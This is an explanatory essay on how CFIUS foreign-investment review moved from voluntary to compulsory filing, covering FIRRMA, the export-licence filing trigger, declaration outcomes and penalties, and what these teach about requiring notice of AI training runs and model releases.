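# Compulsory notice in US foreign-investment review and what it teaches about notifying AI training runs and releases

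## Why investment review moved from voluntary to compulsory filing

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is an interagency body that reviews foreign investments in American businesses, and some foreign purchases of American land, for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices, including Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy, have a vote. Until 2018 investors generally chose whether to tell CFIUS about a deal. Some must now notify it before the deal closes, and legislators have begun to write comparable duties for companies that train large AI models.

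### What CFIUS can do to a deal

Heath Tarbert, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, outlined the history of CFIUS in Senate testimony in January 2018. President Ford created the committee in 1975, amid worry that newly rich oil exporters would buy key American assets, but it could only monitor and report. After a run of Japanese acquisitions, Congress in 1988 let the President block a foreign takeover on security grounds without first declaring an emergency. In 2007, Congress wrote the committee and its procedures into law.

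According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS can clear a deal outright or clear it on conditions, called mitigation. The company might have to limit who sees a technology or enters a site, or give the government a right to object to certain business decisions. If no conditions would be adequate, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to suspend or prohibit it. Prohibiting a completed deal can mean ordering the buyer to sell.

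Presidents rarely block foreign investments. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, counted four presidential prohibitions since 1975. But parties who expect a refusal tend to withdraw first. In 2016, they abandoned five deals because of security concerns at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), while the President blocked one. About a tenth of the 172 deals CFIUS reviewed that year ended with conditions.

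### Why investors filed voluntarily

Filing took time and let the government examine the business closely. Before 2018, CFIUS had 30 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, and parties who withdrew and refiled started a new review period. Investors still filed, and CFIUS opened 238 reviews in 2017.

Companies filed voluntarily largely for what the rules call safe harbor. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President will reopen it unless the parties misstated something material or seriously breached the conditions. A deal that nobody filed has no such protection. CFIUS's *Annual Report* for 2016 and 2017, the last full years of the old system, notes that the committee could review pending or completed deals without a filing if they might raise security concerns. A buyer who has paid for a company and merged its staff has far more to lose from an order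 to sell than one still negotiating.

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in March 2012 without filing. According to JD Supra, it filed in June, after the purchase, because it had learned that CFIUS was about to open a review on its own. The sites were close to a sensitive military facility. CFIUS stopped construction, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls sued, and in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The ruling concerned procedure, so CFIUS could still review a deal after closing.

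The incentive was real, and officials at one member agency cited it when GAO auditors asked about making review compulsory for every covered transaction (a deal that CFIUS has legal power to review). But it worked only on buyers who thought CFIUS might notice the deal and who had enough at stake to care. A multinational paying billions for a chipmaker was such a buyer, but a fund putting a million dollars into a two-year-old start-up probably was not, and its investment often fell outside CFIUS's powers anyway.

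### What voluntary filing missed

CFIUS missed some deals it had the power to review because nobody filed them. Others fell outside its powers, so filing them would have achieved nothing.

Agencies had to look for unfiled deals themselves, mostly in public data on mergers, and several told GAO that they lacked the staff to do it properly. One agency examined 2,683 potential cases in 2016, roughly 38% more than in 2014. Many were surely harmless, but the whole committee had only 91 assigned staff that year, who also had to review 172 filed deals. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of reviews rose by 55% while staff grew by 11%. An unfiled deal had often closed by the time anyone found it, which made it harder to design conditions for it.

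CFIUS could review a merger, acquisition or takeover only if the deal could give a foreign party control of an American business, meaning the power to decide important matters. An investor with a small stake, a board observer seat and access to engineering details did not necessarily have control. Tarbert told the senators that some parties might be deliberately structuring deals to fall just short of control, and that others were moving technology and expertise into joint ventures abroad. He also pointed out that CFIUS could review the purchase of a business next to a sensitive military base, but not the purchase of the land next to it, where the buyer could then set up a business.

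*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), the study that most influenced Congress, was about small stakes in young companies. It came from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that works with start-ups, and was written by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh. An earlier version went into the record of the Senate Banking Committee's September 2017 hearing, *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. By January 2018, the committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, was describing the study as the reputed catalyst for much of the reform effort.

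DIUx's figures come from a commercial database of venture deals. Investors from mainland China and Hong Kong took part in 29 American deals in 2010 and 271 in 2015. The 2015 deals were worth $11.5 billion, or almost 16% of the value of all technology venture deals that year. That total includes the money every other investor put into those rounds, and DIUx estimates the Chinese contribution at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. About a third of the deals from 2010 to 2017 were seed or angel rounds, typically the first investment in an unproven idea. Chinese investors joined 81 financings of AI companies over the same period.

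Brown and Singh complained that the government did not monitor venture investing at all and that CFIUS, its tool for reviewing foreign investment, covered only controlling stakes. Their list of gaps in CFIUS's coverage also included technology licences, joint ventures to which the American side contributes know-how, and assets bought out of bankruptcy. They listed voluntary reporting as a weakness too.

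The study shows that Chinese investors were present when young companies raised money, and it discusses this alongside espionage, cyber theft and Beijing's published industrial plans. But it has few cases of a technology leaving the country through a minority stake. Crapo in effect acknowledged this gap when he opened the January hearing (printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform*, 2019), saying the committee would benefit from learning how many deals might be getting round CFIUS and whether any had already transferred critical technology. A sceptic could fairly say that nobody had shown a loss, and a supporter could reply that nobody would be able to while the government kept no record of the investments. The supporter's argument is a good reason to require reporting, but a weaker reason to block deals.

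### The objections, and what Congress enacted

Witnesses at the same hearing mostly attacked the bill's breadth. Christopher Padilla of IBM supported closing the gaps in the review of inbound investment, but objected that the draft also covered American companies' technology deals abroad. He expected that to push the caseload from about 250 a year into the thousands, and he thought export controls agreed with allies were the better tool. Scott Kupor, speaking for the venture capital industry, worried about funds with foreign limited partners, the passive investors who supply a fund's money. He said these investors see valuations and accounts but have no say in where the money goes. He warned that if foreign investment became harder, the capital would go to other countries.

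Compulsory filing also drew objections when GAO asked officials and outside experts about it. Most member agencies said they didn't have enough staff to handle a filing for every covered transaction. A few feared the volume would make it harder to spot the cases that deserved attention. Requiring filings only for certain countries or sectors would reduce the number, but some officials thought any list of countries or sectors would soon go out of date. A few of the outside experts suggested a filing fee to pay for the work.

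Congress settled on a duty for part of the field. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) first widened what CFIUS may review. It added certain purchases and leases of property within air or maritime ports, or close to military bases and other sensitive government sites, and deals designed to evade review. It also added non-controlling investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. An investment of that last kind counts only if it gives the foreigner something beyond money:

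- access to technical information that is not public,
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there or the right to nominate someone, or
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

The critics won changes to the bill. The final definition of a covered transaction omits outbound technology deals, whose proposed inclusion had alarmed IBM, and a companion part of the same law rebuilt the export control system instead. The law also exempts foreign limited partners if an American general partner runs the fund and the limited partners neither control it nor see technical secrets.

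FIRRMA then created the declaration, a short filing that should not generally exceed five pages and that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Parties can still file the older, longer notice instead. Filing one or the other became compulsory for two categories of deal. Congress itself required a filing when a foreign investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive kinds of business. A voting interest under 10% cannot count as substantial. Congress also let CFIUS require filings for deals involving critical technology and choose which deals to cover. CFIUS now chooses them mainly by asking whether the technology would need an export licence to reach the investor.

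Filing is still voluntary outside those categories. Congress ordered CFIUS to establish a process for identifying covered transactions that parties did not file, whether or not filing was required, from information "reasonably available". A Treasury team now does this work.

### Telling a government about an AI model

In AI, the event to report is a computation or the use of the resulting model, rather than a deal. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The developer passes text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, measures the error in the network's predictions, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps a great many times.

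Legislators measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. That is above one common compute threshold, 10^25, and below another, 10^26. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 such chips for a little over three months. Developers can estimate a run's operation count before starting, which is much of the measure's appeal to people drafting a law.

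A law could require a developer to give notice at several points in a model's life. Before training, the developer can report the run's planned size, the hardware and the security around it, but can only estimate what the model will be able to do. When the run crosses a threshold, the developer can give a firm figure for its size, but the model may still be unfinished. Before staff or the company's own automated systems start using the model, the developer can test it. Before release, the developer should have more test results to report, but the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

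Notification is often confused with publication, registration and approval. Notification means telling the government something, while publication means telling everyone. A law can require either without the other. CFIUS, for example, must keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with some exceptions. Registration means getting onto a list. A few of GAO's outside experts preferred that for foreign investment, on the model of securities regulation, because a list of all covered transactions would help officials look for risky ones without a full filing for each. Approval means getting permission before going ahead. FIRRMA penalises the failure to file a mandatory declaration, but the power to prohibit the deal comes from a separate part of the statute. Similarly, a law that makes a developer report a training run leaves the developer free to continue, unless that law or another adds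 a power to intervene.

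## The filing trigger: from industry codes to export control lists

FIRRMA left CFIUS to decide which critical-technology deals investors must report. The Treasury, which writes the committee's rules, based the requirement on industry in November 2018 and switched to export licences in October 2020. Both rules started from the same statutory definition of critical technology.

### What counts as a critical technology

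Critical technologies are mostly things whose export another agency already controls. The eCFR's *Critical technologies*, the government's online text of the regulation, lists:

- military goods and services on the US Munitions List, which the State Department runs,
- items on the Commerce Control List, if the reason for control is an agreement with other countries, regional stability or surreptitious listening,
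- nuclear facilities, equipment, materials and know-how under the export rules of the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and
- emerging and foundational technologies that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed alongside FIRRMA.

The Commerce Control List matters most for civilian technology. It is run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of exports of dual-use goods and technology (those with both civilian and military uses). Each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. BIS controls many ordinary electronics only for anti-terrorism reasons, so they are on the list but are not critical technologies.

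### Twenty-seven industries

FIRRMA delayed most of CFIUS's new powers for up to 18 months but let the committee try any of them early. The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) used that permission to start compulsory filing on 10 November 2018. The pilot program covered an American business if it produced, designed, tested, manufactured, fabricated or developed a critical technology and either used that technology in its own work in one of 27 listed industries or designed it specifically for one of them. Steptoe's *Treasury Creates CFIUS Pilot Program and Releases Interim Regulations* highlights semiconductors, aircraft, computer storage, telephone apparatus and ball bearings among the listed industries.

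Investors had to file at least 45 days before they expected to close the deal. The duty covered both takeovers and the non-controlling stakes in critical-technology businesses that FIRRMA had opened to review. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign company must file when it buys 4% of a manufacturer and gains the right to observe board meetings.

The Treasury put the program into force without first inviting comments, arguing that a delay would give hostile investors time to buy what they wanted. It also exempted no country, because it wanted a full picture of foreign investment in these industries and believed that the investors of most concern were getting better at routing money through companies in other jurisdictions.

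The industries came from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), a set of codes designed mainly for economic statistics. Venable's *Treasury Unveils Final Rules for CFIUS* (2020) points out that businesses choose their own codes. A code also describes a line of business, which can be a poor guide to how sensitive a technology is. The current text of the filing rule, the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, still includes an example from this period. A foreign investor took a 4% stake and an observer's seat in a company that made a critical technology as an off-the-shelf product and sold it to buyers in various industries, some of them on the list. The investor did not have to file, because the company had not designed the product specifically for a listed industry.

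When the full FIRRMA regulations took effect on 13 February 2020, they kept the industry test. The Treasury Department acknowledged complaints that parties struggled to tell whether a business had the necessary link to an industry code. Some commenters wanted no compulsory filing for critical technology, and others wanted it only for emerging and foundational technologies. The Treasury kept compulsory filing but shortened the required notice to 30 days before closing and added exemptions, including one for certain encryption technology and one for funds that US nationals manage and ultimately control. It rejected a proposal to let individual "trusted investors" skip filing, at least until it had more data. It also said it expected to replace the industry test with one based on export licensing.

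### The switch to export licensing

The Treasury published its proposal, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), in the Federal Register in May 2020. Its main reason was that CFIUS could reuse decisions the export control agencies had already made. Those agencies decide whether an export needs a licence based on the particular item, the recipient and the destination country, and mostly for national security reasons.

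The Treasury also cited more than a year's experience of assessing compulsory declarations, but did not say what it had learned. In *CFIUS Proposes to Modify its Critical Technology Mandatory Filing Regime* (2020), the law firm Orrick plausibly inferred from this that the industry codes had not been good at identifying the most sensitive investments.

The Treasury expected the new test to add little work for businesses with critical technologies. It argued that these businesses know, or should know, which export controls apply to them, and that they regularly check when a foreign investor appears.

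Lawyers disagreed about whether the change would widen or narrow the duty to file. Dechert's *CFIUS Publishes Proposed Rule to Change Mandatory Declaration Requirements* (2020) expected fewer deals to need filing. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Would Broaden CFIUS Mandatory Notification Requirements* predicted a significant expansion, because the duty would no longer be limited to 27 industries and would apply even to technology that a company never sells or exports, such as its own manufacturing process. The two predictions described different deals. Companies outside the listed industries now have to check every foreign investor, while companies inside them no longer have to file for investors from countries to which they could export freely.

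The final rule took effect on 15 October 2020.

| Period | Businesses covered | Does the investor's country matter? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2018 to 12 February 2020 | Critical technology with a link to one of 27 industries | No | 45 days before closing |
| 13 February to 14 October 2020 | The same | Only through an exemption for investors from a few allied states | 30 days before closing |
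| Since 15 October 2020 | Critical technology that would need a US regulatory authorization to go to the investor or its main owners | Yes | 30 days before closing |

### How the current test works

The parties to a deal that CFIUS has power to review now have to work through four questions:

1. Does the American business produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a critical technology?
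2. How do the export rules classify that technology?
3. Would the business need a US regulatory authorization to send it to this investor, or to anyone with a large enough voting interest in the investor?
4. If so, does one of three licence exceptions apply?

The verbs in the first question are broad, but they don't include buying or using. A company that designs export-controlled chips is a critical-technology business, but buying such chips, even in large numbers, does not make a company one. Treasury guidance adds that merely checking the fit and form of a component does not count as testing it, and that a company that has stopped making a critical technology still counts if it keeps the ability to make it.

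Companies usually classify their own products. Their engineers and lawyers compare a product's technical characteristics with the entries on the control lists, and the entry they choose determines which countries they need a licence to export it to.

A US regulatory authorization is usually an export licence from Commerce or a licence or other approval from State. Some nuclear technologies instead need approval from the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The export in the third question is hypothetical. The parties treat the investor as the end user and ask whether sending the technology to that investor would need permission. They determine the destination country by a company's principal place of business or an individual's nationality.

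The Treasury Department's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), also requires them to run the same check on anyone who directly or indirectly holds 25% or more of the investor's voting interest. One commenter wanted a 50% threshold, but the Treasury refused because someone with less than half could still have significant influence over the American business and its technology.

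For indirect holdings, the rule treats a parent as owning all of its subsidiary. Suppose a holding company owns 60% of an intermediate company, which owns 30% of the investor. The holding company counts as having 30% of the investor, so the parties must check its country too, even though multiplying the stakes would give 18%, which is below the threshold. The parties must also add together the stakes of foreign holders who are related, act in concert or belong to the same foreign government. If a general partner runs the investing fund, the parties look for anyone with 25% of the interest in the general partner.

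Licence exceptions complicate the last question. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines one as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. There are many of them, and CFIUS ignores all but three:

- ENC, for encryption products,
- TSU, for certain technology and software that BIS leaves largely unrestricted, and
- the part of STA, or strategic trade authorization, that covers exports to a group of close allies.

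A company may therefore be free to ship its product to a country without a licence while an investor from that country still has to file. In one of the Treasury's examples, an exception outside the three makes the export lawful, but the filing is compulsory anyway. The Treasury relied on national security grounds in choosing which exceptions to recognise.

Of the three, ENC probably exempts the largest number of ordinary software companies from filing. A Sheppard Mullin article in the National Law Review (2020) notes that ENC covers much mass-market and open-source encryption. To rely on it, a company must have done whatever BIS requires before an export, even if it never intends to export. For some encryption products, the company only has to self-classify the product, but for others it must send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days.

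Whether a product counts as a critical technology depends on the controls in force when the parties sign a binding agreement or take an equivalent earlier step. If the government adds a company's product to the Munitions List between signing and closing, the parties do not have to file, though CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. The Treasury's first proposal had no such cut-off date, and a commenter pointed out that BIS can change its controls with immediate effect.

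Some investors do not have to file, whatever the technology. They include US-managed funds whose foreign limited partners stay passive, and certain investors from states that CFIUS has formally excepted. The first excepted states were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

### One company, two investors

Suppose an American company designs a sensor that BIS controls under an agreement with other countries. Exporting the sensor requires a licence for Country G but not for Country F. A company from each country offers to buy 4% of the business, with an observer's seat on the board. No exemption or licence exception applies.

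The company from Country G must file at least 30 days before closing. The company from Country F need not file, but CFIUS can still review its investment because the observer's seat and the critical technology are enough to give it jurisdiction. Under the pilot program, both companies would have had to file, but only if the sensor had a link to a listed industry.

Now suppose a citizen of Country G owns 25% of the voting shares in the Country F company. That company must also file, because the American business would need a licence to send the sensor to the shareholder. The company would not have to file if the shareholder held 24% and had no connection with any other owner.

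The Treasury added this check on owners to address its 2018 concern about money routed through third countries. The check works for a large shareholder whose identity the parties can establish. But several unconnected investors from Country G could together own most of a company in Country F without any of them reaching 25%.

### Foreign governments

The other filing duty, which Congress wrote into FIRRMA itself, depends on who owns the investor. A filing is compulsory if a single foreign state holds 49% or more of the voting interest in a foreign investor, and that investor acquires 25% or more of the voting interest in an American business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For a fund run by a general partner, the 49% test applies to the state's share of the general partner. Holdings by excepted states do not count.

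The duty does not depend on whether an export licence is needed, so it covers infrastructure and data companies that have no critical technology. A private foreign investor would never have to file for these companies. But the duty does not cover a state-owned fund that buys 20% of a chip designer. That fund has to file only if exporting the chips to it would require a licence.

### What another agency's list adds

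Morrison Foerster (2020) expected the change to make businesses easier to classify, since export licensing requirements tend to be more precise and less subjective than industry codes. Many entries on the Commerce Control List give measurable limits for properties such as speed, frequency or accuracy. Two engineers can usually agree on whether a product exceeds such a limit, but they might well disagree about whether the company designed it "specifically" for use in telephone manufacturing.

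CFIUS's coverage also changes whenever the export control lists do, without a new CFIUS rule. In January 2020, BIS began to require licences for software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. HSF Kramer's *US Treasury Department Issues Final Regulations Expanding CFIUS* (2020) predicted that this would bring more deals before CFIUS. Under the pilot program, by contrast, the Treasury would have had to amend its annex to add a new industry.

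The biggest gain from switching to export control lists is probably that the duty to file can vary by the investor's country. The pilot program put a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state laboratory under the same duty. Export licensing rules for each item differ by country, and according to a prediction published on JD Supra, countries with relatively permissive treatment would produce fewer filings. That would leave CFIUS's staff more time for filings from other countries.

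### Where the borrowed list fails

The system depends on companies classifying their own technology correctly, and many have had little reason to do so. A start-up that has never exported anything may not have classified its products, let alone an internal process it never intends to sell. The Treasury's statement that such companies "should be aware" of export controls describes what the law expects, and some companies won't be aware of them. The Treasury's best estimate was that the rule might affect 576 small businesses, the number that took part in foreign investments worth under $50 million in 2018, though it acknowledged that this was a rough proxy. JD Supra's *Proposed Changes To CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements* advised investors and companies to check classifications early in a deal.

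If a company honestly but wrongly concludes that its product needs no export licence, nobody files, and the mistake is hard for CFIUS to notice because it has no filing to check. Where License Exception ENC lets a company classify its own encryption product, that classification can remove the filing duty before any official has looked at it.

New technologies may also take a long time to reach the lists. Congress told the government in August 2018 to identify emerging and foundational technologies. More than three years later, BIS was still asking the public whether to control brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a person's brain to a computer. Visual Compliance's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021) quotes BIS's admission that some items of potential concern were not yet on the list "because they are emerging technologies". BIS has reasons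 to be slow, since a control on a young technology can push research abroad and works better if allies adopt it too. But these reasons for hesitating to restrict exports are much weaker reasons for not finding out who is investing.

The lists affect which investments CFIUS can review as well as which must be filed, because FIRRMA gave CFIUS power over minority investments only in certain kinds of business. Until a technology is listed, CFIUS may be unable to review a minority investment in a company developing it, even if the investor gains a board seat and access to the engineering files.

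### AI model weights

The trigger covers companies that design advanced AI chips, because BIS already controls the chips. Companies that train AI models might have joined them in January 2025, when BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. The control, number 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, covered the unpublished weights of models above a compute threshold.

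4E091 could affect CFIUS only if its reason for control was listed in the definition of critical technology. BIS put the licence requirement among its regional stability controls, and regional stability is on that list. A company that developed a model covered by 4E091 would therefore have been developing a critical technology.

The effect on filing would have been large. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the licence requirement as worldwide, so for filing purposes nearly every foreign investor would have counted as needing a licence. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that BIS created a new licence exception for weights going to allied countries. But CFIUS's rule lists the exceptions it accepts, and the new one is not among them. A Japanese company could have received the weights without a licence and would still have had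 to file before taking a board seat at the developer. A purely passive investor would not have had to file.

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the agency's head told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS thought the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries it had placed in a lower tier. These reasons concern exports, mainly of chips, and have little to do with who should own shares in an AI developer. But because CFIUS tied its filing trigger to BIS's list, the trigger depends on decisions BIS makes for such reasons.

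The rule may also still be in effect even though BIS has stopped enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury, writing after GAO's legal opinion on the matter, treated it as formally in effect until BIS rescinds it through ordinary rulemaking. The CFIUS regulation depends on whether an export "would" require an authorization, and makes no exception for a control that BIS has left in place but does not enforce. Read literally, the regulation may have required foreign investors in the largest AI developers to file all along. CFIUS seems unlikely to penalise anyone for relying on what BIS said, but a careful lawyer would have a reason to recommend filing.

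### A licence demand addressed to one company

The government can also require a single company to obtain a licence, as it did with an AI developer in June 2026. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without adding anything to the Commerce Control List.

A demand of this kind would probably not make investors file. CFIUS's rule applies only if the technology is critical and sending it to the investor would require a US regulatory authorization. A letter can meet the second condition, because CFIUS defines that term to include any Commerce licence under the export regulations. But it does not make the model a critical technology, because the model would have to be on the Commerce Control List for one of the recognised reasons. A company could therefore need the government's permission to send its model to a foreign investor, while the investor could join the company's board without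 telling CFIUS.

Section 1758 might offer a way round this, because CFIUS's definition includes emerging technologies controlled under that section and does not separately require them to be on the Commerce list. But the section requires agencies to identify those technologies through a joint process with public notice and comment, and a private letter to one company would be hard to present as the result of that process.

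The answer changes if the model is already on the list. Suppose BIS had required licences for a class of models only when they went to certain countries, and then wrote to one developer extending the requirement to all other countries. Investors from the newly affected countries would have to file before taking a qualifying stake in that developer, but not in its competitors. The Treasury's 2020 rule supports this reading, since it notes that some named foreign recipients face licence requirements beyond the usual ones. But an investor might not know about the letter unless the developer disclosed it.

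CFIUS could still review a takeover of a developer with no listed technology, or a smaller investment if the developer held sensitive personal data, such as certain kinds of data on more than a million people. But the licence-based filing duty does not apply to a business that qualifies only because of its data. Filing would be voluntary unless a foreign government had a large enough share of the investor.

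Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that the committee was scrutinizing autonomous AI agents most closely. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June 2026 that AI was difficult to treat as a standalone technology because companies were building it into almost every product. A control list, however, has to describe AI separately, in terms narrow enough to leave out ordinary software and clear enough for a company to apply to itself. BIS addressed this in 4E091 by counting the operations used in training.

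## What a filing sets in motion and what silence costs

Parties who must file can meet the 30-day deadline with either a declaration or a full notice. Those who expect no trouble tend to prefer the declaration.

### What goes into a declaration

Congress wanted declarations to be short, but the regulations list 24 kinds of information (CustomsMobile's *§ 800.401* reproduces them, along with the sections that follow it). The parties must give the deal's value, structure and every source of financing, state what share of the votes the investor will hold, and attach the agreement. They must also say whether the investor will get any right, such as a board seat, that can bring a small stake within CFIUS's powers.

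The filing describes any critical technology the American business works on, with its export classification numbers, and lists the business's recent government contracts. It gives the address or coordinates of every site the business operates. The investor's ownership chart must extend to the ultimate parent, name anyone who holds more than 5% of that parent if the parent is public, and show any foreign government's stake.

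Each party certifies its own information. The parties can also stipulate, or formally concede, that CFIUS has jurisdiction. A party that does so gives up the right to contest this later, but CFIUS can still disagree.

The duty to file applies to both the American company and the investor. Either can file alone, but CFIUS may then ask for a full notice if the declaration leaves too much out.

### Thirty days and four possible answers

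A Treasury official called the Staff Chairperson first checks that the declaration is complete. In 2025 this took an average of 6.87 days, according to CFIUS. The committee's 30-day assessment begins only after the official accepts the declaration and passes it on.

During the assessment, staff can invite the parties to a meeting or send them questions. The parties have two business days to reply unless they get an extension. CFIUS can reject the declaration if they miss that deadline, if the deal changes materially or if new information contradicts what they filed. The parties can then resubmit, but they normally may not close the deal for another 30 days.

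At the end of the assessment, CFIUS gives one of four answers:

- It clears the deal, which brings safe harbor.
- It is unable to reach a conclusion from the declaration, and the parties may file a notice if they want clearance.
- It asks for a notice because the deal may raise national security considerations.
- It opens a review on its own authority.

The parties may close at once after either of the first two answers, under the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*. Lawyers call the second answer a "shoulder shrug". Pillsbury notes that it carries no safe harbor. The parties have met their duty to file, but CFIUS can still review the deal later.

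The filing deadline counts back from closing, but the 30-day assessment starts only when the filing is accepted. Parties who file exactly 30 days before closing and wait the average week for acceptance will get their answer about a week after their planned closing date. The pilot program's 45-day deadline left time for both acceptance and assessment.

Read literally, the current rule requires the parties only to notify CFIUS and then wait 30 days. It does not expressly require them to wait for clearance, though few careful buyers would close before CFIUS decides, because it can suspend a deal or impose conditions during its review.

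A notice takes longer than a declaration. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. Parties who start with a declaration and then have to file a notice could spend up to 135 days under examination, plus the time needed to prepare the notice and get it accepted. Pillsbury reports that 55% of notices went to an investigation in 2025, and that CFIUS used the extension eight times, up from twice in 2024. The firm suggests that parties to riskier deals consider filing a notice at the outset.

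### What happened to the declarations

The annual report for 2025 gives the results for every year since declarations began. Each row of the table omits the few declarations that the parties withdrew or CFIUS rejected.

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Unable to conclude | Notice requested | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 10% |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 32 | 26 | 37% |
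| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 12 | 30 | 73% |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 14 | 50 | 58% |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 6 | 20 | 76% |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 7 | 17 | 78% |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 11 | 36 | 66% |

CFIUS never opened a review on its own authority in response to a declaration. It also used nearly all the time it had for assessments, which lasted a median of 30 days in 2025.

Parties described 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory. They filed the other 89 voluntarily, presumably because they wanted safe harbor without the work of a notice. The count of 51 excludes any mandatory filings that parties made by notice.

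The clearance rate was very low at first, partly because declarations before 2020 were essentially limited to the critical-technology deals in the pilot program. Since February 2020, the parties to any covered transaction have been able to file a declaration, and many of the newly eligible deals are easier to clear.

Officials may also have become more willing to decide. From 2019 to 2020, the share of cases in which CFIUS asked for a notice fell only from 28% to 22%, while the share in which it was unable to conclude fell from 34% to 13%. The committee may have been unable to conclude so often in 2019 because it was still learning what it could establish from a short form, or because its caseload was made up entirely of sensitive technology. The published totals don't separate the two explanations.

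The 2025 drop in the clearance rate also has more than one possible interpretation. CFIUS received 24 more declarations than in 2024 but cleared only one more. Pillsbury suggests that the declaration route may be narrowing. However, the caseload also changed, with mandatory declarations rising from 36 to 51, and the clearance rate was even lower in 2022.

Investors seem to choose between a declaration and a notice according to the reception they expect. Japanese investors filed the most declarations in 2025, with 18, followed by French investors with 14 and Singaporean investors with 13. Chinese investors filed only five declarations but 33 notices, the most from any country, though Pillsbury thinks repeated withdrawal and refiling inflated the notice count.

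The 30-day limit also depends on the government being open. When Congress let funding lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the law paused the deadline in every pending case. An answer due in mid-October would have slipped to late November. CFIUS took longer to accept new filings, too. Pilkerton put the total delay from all the funding lapses at more than 120 days. The committee's timing statistics exclude those days, but the parties still had to wait.

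### The maximum fine

Under the pilot program, the fine for failing to file could be as much as the value of the deal, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 801.409*. The 2020 regulations set the maximum at $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A November 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) raised the $250,000 figure to $5 million, effective 26 December. The maximum for a material misstatement in a filing also rose from $250,000 to $5 million, according to a table by Sullivan & Cromwell (2024).

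For failure to file, the change affects only deals worth less than $5 million:

| Value of the deal | Maximum fine before | Maximum fine now |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $250,000 | $5 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The Treasury explained that some deals are too small for their value to be an adequate limit on the fine. It also noted that the $250,000 figure was more than 15 years old and that the statute sets no maximum. The increase affects the small early investments that worried Brown and Singh. An investor paying $1 million for a stake now risks a $5 million fine.

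One commenter objected that most violations are unintentional. The Treasury replied that a violation does not automatically lead to a fine and that CFIUS would keep weighing the circumstances of each case.

The same rule made it riskier to mislead CFIUS about a deal nobody filed. The committee can now ask the parties for information to determine whether they had to file. If it asks in writing, sets a deadline and warns of the penalty, it can fine them up to $5 million for a material misstatement in the reply.

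### What CFIUS has done to people who did not file

CFIUS's *Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines* treat a missed mandatory filing as a violation and list aggravating and mitigating factors. Officials consider the harm to national security, whether the party acted carelessly or on purpose, how senior the people involved were, and how well the party knew the CFIUS process. A party that reports its own failure gets credit, but less if officials had already discovered the problem or were about to. Anyone facing a fine has 20 business days to ask CFIUS to reconsider.

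CFIUS published nine fines for 2018 to 2024, and none was for failure to file. Eight were for breaches of existing CFIUS agreements or orders. The largest was $60 million against T-Mobile, for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. The ninth was $1.25 million, for a notice that included forged documents and signatures. Every fined party was therefore already dealing with CFIUS when the violation occurred.

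That list was unchanged at the end of July 2026, and the annual report published on 7 August disclosed no fines for 2025. No fine for failing to make a mandatory CFIUS filing appears to have become public since. Pillsbury cautions that there may still have been fines in 2025. It also counts five fines in 2024, while CFIUS's list describes four, so the list may be incomplete.

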